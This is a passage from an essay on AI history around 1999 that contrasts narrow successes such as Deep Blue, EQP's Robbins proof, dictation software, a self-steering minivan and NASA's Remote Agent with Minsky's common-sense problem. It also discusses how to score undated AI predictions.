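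He also considered a shortcut, a system that would gather its knowledge from the whole web with the help of millions of volunteers, but he expected several problems. Much common-sense knowledge had never been recorded because it had always seemed too obvious to describe. Any child knows, for example, that string can pull an object but can't push it. To learn a fact, a program would also first need a suitable way to represent it, and it would need a way to determine which changes to itself were improvements.

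Since then, large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have acquired much everyday knowledge without anyone writing frames or axioms for them. The unrecorded knowledge Minsky described proved less of an obstacle than it looked, because although people seldom write that string can't push, they write plenty that would make no sense if it could. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from seed questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try at all four questions in a closely related group. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Only 16 of the questions are about common-sense and physical reasoning, so the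 test mainly measures how reliable the models are at easy tasks of many kinds. SimpleBench, a text-only test with over 200 questions on space and time, social situations and trick questions, is closer to Minsky's subject. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. Its makers had claimed that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have now crossed out that claim.

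## What AI could and could not do around 1999

In the 1990s, while Lenat's staff were still typing everyday facts into Cyc, other researchers built systems that had almost no common-sense knowledge. These systems beat the world chess champion, proved a theorem that had been open for sixty years, took dictation, steered a car across the United States and ran a spacecraft, but none of them could have followed the story of Jane and the silent piggy bank.

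### Five systems that worked

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. Herbert Simon had expected a computer champion by 1967. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the machine had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match.

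Deep Blue looked ahead through possible chess moves and replies, scored each final position by how good it was for White, and worked backwards, assuming at each step that White would pick the highest score and Black the lowest. A shortcut called alpha-beta search let it skip lines of play that couldn't change its choice of move. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, estimated in David Stork's collection *HAL's Legacy* (1997) that the shortcut cuts the number of positions to examine after five moves from trillions to millions.

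Deep Blue relied mostly on fast search, but it scored positions using human chess knowledge. The 1997 version scored more than 8,000 features of a position, and its designers aimed, according to their slides for the Hot Chips conference, to include every evaluation term from chess books. Kasparov had won an earlier match in 1996. In the last game of that match, Deep Blue was a pawn ahead, but its pieces were all trapped, and it had failed to detect the danger many moves earlier. The team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch improving the scoring. The new chips scored trapped pieces and many other features, but none of this chess knowledge was useful outside the game.

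Simon had also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem, and *The Mechanization of Mathematics* treats a 1996 result as the fulfilment of that prediction. The theorem concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write + for "or" and n for "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three rules are enough to define the whole subject: the order of a sum doesn't matter, its grouping doesn't matter, and

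n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The equation is easy to verify in ordinary logic. The first inner part, n(x + y), is true when x and y are both false. The second, n(x + n(y)), is true when x is false and y is true. So one of them is true exactly when x is false, and the outer "not" turns this back into x. The hard part was proving that only Boolean algebras obey the three rules.

In *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, McCune (1996) reported that his program EQP had found the proof after about eight days of searching. EQP built on a result from the early 1980s, when S. Winker showed by hand, using ideas from earlier computer searches, that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP started from the assumption that no such pair existed and derived consequences until it reached a contradiction. This was a success for search using a few exactly stated rules and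 a target chosen by people. McCune's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications but no known practical ones.

Dictation software relied on statistics. A typical program cut the sound into short slices, sorted each slice into one of a few hundred classes, and compared the result with models built from large collections of recorded speech. In the standard formulation, it looks for the words W that make this product as large as possible, where A is the sound:

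P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is how likely those words are to produce that sound, and the second is how likely anyone is to say them. "Recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, so the choice between them usually has to depend on the second factor.

Ray Kurzweil, whose company sold dictation software, wrote in *HAL's Legacy* that research systems recognized about 97% of words in continuous business English. These systems ran much slower than a person talks. His own product had a vocabulary of 60,000 words, but users had to pause after each word. When he played it the soundtrack of *2001*, it recognized a few of the astronaut Dave's short replies and five increasingly plaintive cries of "HAL". The test was easy because Kurzweil chose the lines and had trained the program on two of the phrases, though not on Dave's voice. He expected continuous dictation software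 to go on sale by early 1998, and Dragon Systems released a product in 1997.

Highway driving needed less knowledge than it might seem to. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. The steering program tried several possible curves for the road ahead and kept the one that best lined up the lane markings and other features in the camera image. It depended on fast image processing and a very simple model of a road. An earlier program from the same laboratory had used a neural network that learned from human driving.

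Remote Agent, a NASA program that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of one week in May 1999, relied on represented knowledge. Ground staff gave it goals, and it worked out the commands. One part made the plan, another carried it out, and a third diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's readings with a model of how its components should behave. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that the program met 100% of the experiment's objectives, in sessions of 29 and six hours. A timing bug interrupted the test, although the team had run the program about 3,000 times beforehand. A spacecraft suits this method unusually well because engineers have designed every part and can write down what it does.

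### What was missing

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers had responded to the problem of common sense by choosing tasks that didn't require it. Chess, algebra and spacecraft fit that description. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998), he argued that a single everyday rule can be surprisingly hard to write down. His example, which seems to come from the story of Jane's kite, is that people don't want a second one of something they already have. The rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a person with too many marbles or one giant cookie.

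A default can handle any one of these cases once a programmer has thought of it. Dreyfus argued that nobody knows where the list ends, or which frame it belongs in. According to his lecture, Minsky had once thought that about 100,000 facts would be enough for common sense, but a generation later considered AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on. In a 1998 interview reproduced on the blog Afflictor, Minsky put common sense at "30 or 50 million things about the world", at least 300 times the earlier figure.

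Computer vision was also limited. Programs could find edges, track faces and recognize a few expressions, such as surprise or disgust. Azriel Rosenfeld, a specialist in computer vision, predicted in *HAL's Legacy* that computers would reliably recognize a wide variety of objects and actions by 2001, which turned out to be much too early. Stork was more pessimistic and suspected that the ability to describe any scene would be among the last that computers acquired.

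A household robot would have needed this kind of vision as well as everyday knowledge and capable hands. The minivan could treat most of what it saw as either road or not road, but a robot tidying a kitchen has to know that it can throw away an empty carton and not a full one. Minsky said in 1998 that a computer housekeeper was harder to make than a computer chess player, because the housekeeper meets a wider range of situations. Cog, a humanoid at MIT, was probably the most ambitious attempt at a general robot. It was meant to have something like a childhood and learn by playing with real objects, according to Hubbard (1997) in *Review of HAL's Legacy*, but in 1997 this was still mostly a plan.

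### Steady progress or starting again?

These results make it possible to test whether progress was steady, as Minsky's 1976 draft pictured it, or whether researchers had to solve the same problems again, as McCarthy suspected they would.

| Task | Early version | What worked in the 1990s | Did the early approach grow into it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs that imitated human reasoning about moves | Very fast search with hand-made scoring | Mostly no |
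| Proof | Short proofs from a few axioms | Much longer searches of the same kind | Yes |
| Dictation | Ten spoken digits matched against stored patterns | Statistical models built from recorded speech | No |
| Driving | A robot that planned its way around tidy rooms | Fast image processing and a simple road model | No |
| Planning | Stacking toy blocks | Planning with a detailed model of one spacecraft | Largely |

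This comparison is fairly favorable to McCarthy. Chess programmers tried for years to copy human players and made little progress. That changed in 1973, when David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote a program that relied on brute-force search. Campbell says almost all good chess programs since then had built on their work. Their approach wasn't completely new, since Claude Shannon had proposed a chess machine in 1950 and researchers already understood alpha-beta search in the 1960s.

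Speech recognition shows how both men could have been partly right. Kurzweil gives almost the same accuracy for three systems from different decades. In 1952 a Bell Labs machine recognized the ten spoken digits with 97% accuracy. In the 1970s a system by F. Itakura got 97.3% on 200 Japanese words spoken over the telephone. In the 1990s research systems reached about 97% on business English, with very large vocabularies and without pauses between words. Progress looks steady if measured only by the size of the task. But the 1952 machine matched sounds against stored patterns, and no amount of work on the patterns for ten digits would have produced a model of which words tend to follow one another.

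Proof and planning support Minsky's picture better, since in both cases a method for small problems grew into one for large problems. In both, as with the toy blocks, somebody can describe the world of the problem completely in advance. Where that wasn't possible, either other methods replaced the early ones, as in speech, or there was no working successor. In 1999, for example, no program could reliably understand the simple children's stories that Charniak had studied in 1972.

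### Why there was no HAL

Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. In a later interview for Web of Stories, he recalled telling Kubrick that the computers of 2001 would speak well but probably not understand much of what they said. This would have been an excellent forecast, but he told the story when he already knew the outcome. His recollection is also hard to reconcile with his 1967 prediction of near-complete success within a generation.

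In *HAL's Legacy*, Minsky argued that AI had gone wrong because of its early success. In Stork's summary, that success made researchers overconfident, and they moved on to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition before finishing the work on the general principles of learning, reasoning and creativity. The result, in a phrase Hubbard quotes from Minsky, was "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Minsky thought progress towards a HAL required better ways to represent knowledge at several levels. He still estimated that such a machine was between four and 400 years away, the range he had given in 1981.

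He gave a more specific reason in *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). Programmers had to build each expert system from scratch because the previous one had accumulated no common-sense knowledge to reuse. Deep Blue's 8,000 features likewise would not have helped a program take dictation or even play another board game.

He also thought too few people were working on the problem. In *Machines Must Use Their Common Sense*, a 2001 news report, he counted only ten "significant" people who shared his common-sense approach to AI. He compared this with Simon's failed chess prediction, which he blamed on how few people had worked on chess.

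Chess is a weak comparison because progress in it depended so much on computing speed. Campbell reports that each fivefold increase in speed had added about 200 rating points to the Slate and Atkin program, which reached a rating of 2,000 in 1979. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800, so a program would have needed four such increases, or 625 times the speed. If speed doubled every 18 months, that would take about 14 years, or until 1993. The estimate is rough, since gains in speed may count for less near the top, but it is within four years of the actual date, 1997, and doesn't depend on the number of researchers. More researchers in 1960 could not have produced the computers of 1997. Common sense may be different, because nobody had a method for it that only needed faster machines.

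Other contributors to *HAL's Legacy* thought specialized programs were real progress. Roger Schank believed that researchers could already build a computer capable of HAL's conversations without faking it, by giving separate programs the knowledge for separate subjects. This is a strong claim, and Schank's programs would still have had trouble whenever someone changed the subject. Kurzweil expected faster computers and better models of language to keep extending what speech recognition could do. Stork's view fell between theirs and Minsky's. He thought machines had matched or passed HAL at narrow, easily specified tasks, but that chess and lipreading did not lead towards true AI.

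In 1992, Minsky answered complaints about slow progress in AI by pointing to new systems for recognizing patterns and supervising processes, according to MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography*.

Dictation is the strongest evidence for the other side, because people can dictate about almost anything. Stork and Kurzweil disagreed about it within the book. Stork gave choosing among "their", "they're" and "there" as an example of a problem that requires common sense and was still far from solved. Kurzweil wrote that existing systems would have little trouble with "there" at the end of a sentence, since "their" needs a noun after it. He was right about that sentence, and word statistics can settle many others like it. Lenat told IT World Canada that the success rate in speech understanding was "not much better than it was in 1972". That may be fair if understanding means grasping what the speaker wants,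 but it can't be right about transcription.

Minsky's explanation therefore seems right about expert systems and chess but too harsh on speech research. He said the field had neglected general principles, including learning, but speech researchers were working on learning. Their programs learned from examples which words people were likely to say, and so picked up a little of the knowledge that Lenat's staff were entering by hand.

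### Scoring an outlook without dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) offers a way to judge an outlook like Minsky's. It counts any statement as a prediction if it changes what a person should expect. Its types of prediction include dated forecasts, conditional forecasts, claims that a certain plan will work, and claims about what problems AI has to overcome. Minsky's emphasis on common-sense knowledge belongs to the last type, and his fear of the HAL scenario is closest to a conditional forecast.

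Their database contains 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which give a timeline for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. This makes the forecasts easy to compare but can distort them. For example, Minsky's "four to 400 years" from 1981 would become the single year 2183. The article doesn't mention Minsky's 1979 chapter. If the chapter gives no date for human-level AI, its predictions can't be among the 95, though they could be among the other 162.

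A predicted date for human-level AI would probably have told readers little. The expert forecasts were often fifty years apart, and 21 of the 62 put it 16 to 25 years in the future. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts, a slightly larger share. Fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. A 1979 forecast that fit this pattern would have given a year between 1995 and 2004.

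For a claim without a date, Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the part that evidence could contradict. In a 2014 follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, they and ÓhÉigeartaigh apply this to the philosopher J.R. Lucas's argument that AI is impossible because no machine could recognize the truth of a certain statement about itself. They extract the weaker claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. They also warn against strengthening or weakening a claim based on whether one likes its author.

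The testable part of Minsky's outlook is that programs without common-sense knowledge should fail at ordinary tasks. The scorer has to choose the tasks before looking at the results. Otherwise the scorer can blame any failure on a lack of common sense and dismiss any success by calling the task narrow. Minsky supplied a reasonable standard in Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, where he said that none of the thousands of specialized programs that existed by 1980 could do the kinds of things a typical five-year-old can. By that standard, Deep Blue and EQP don't count against the claim, because five-year-olds don't play grandmaster chess or prove theorems in algebra. Dictation is harder to classify, because a five-year-old can't type a business letter but can usually tell which words someone has just said.
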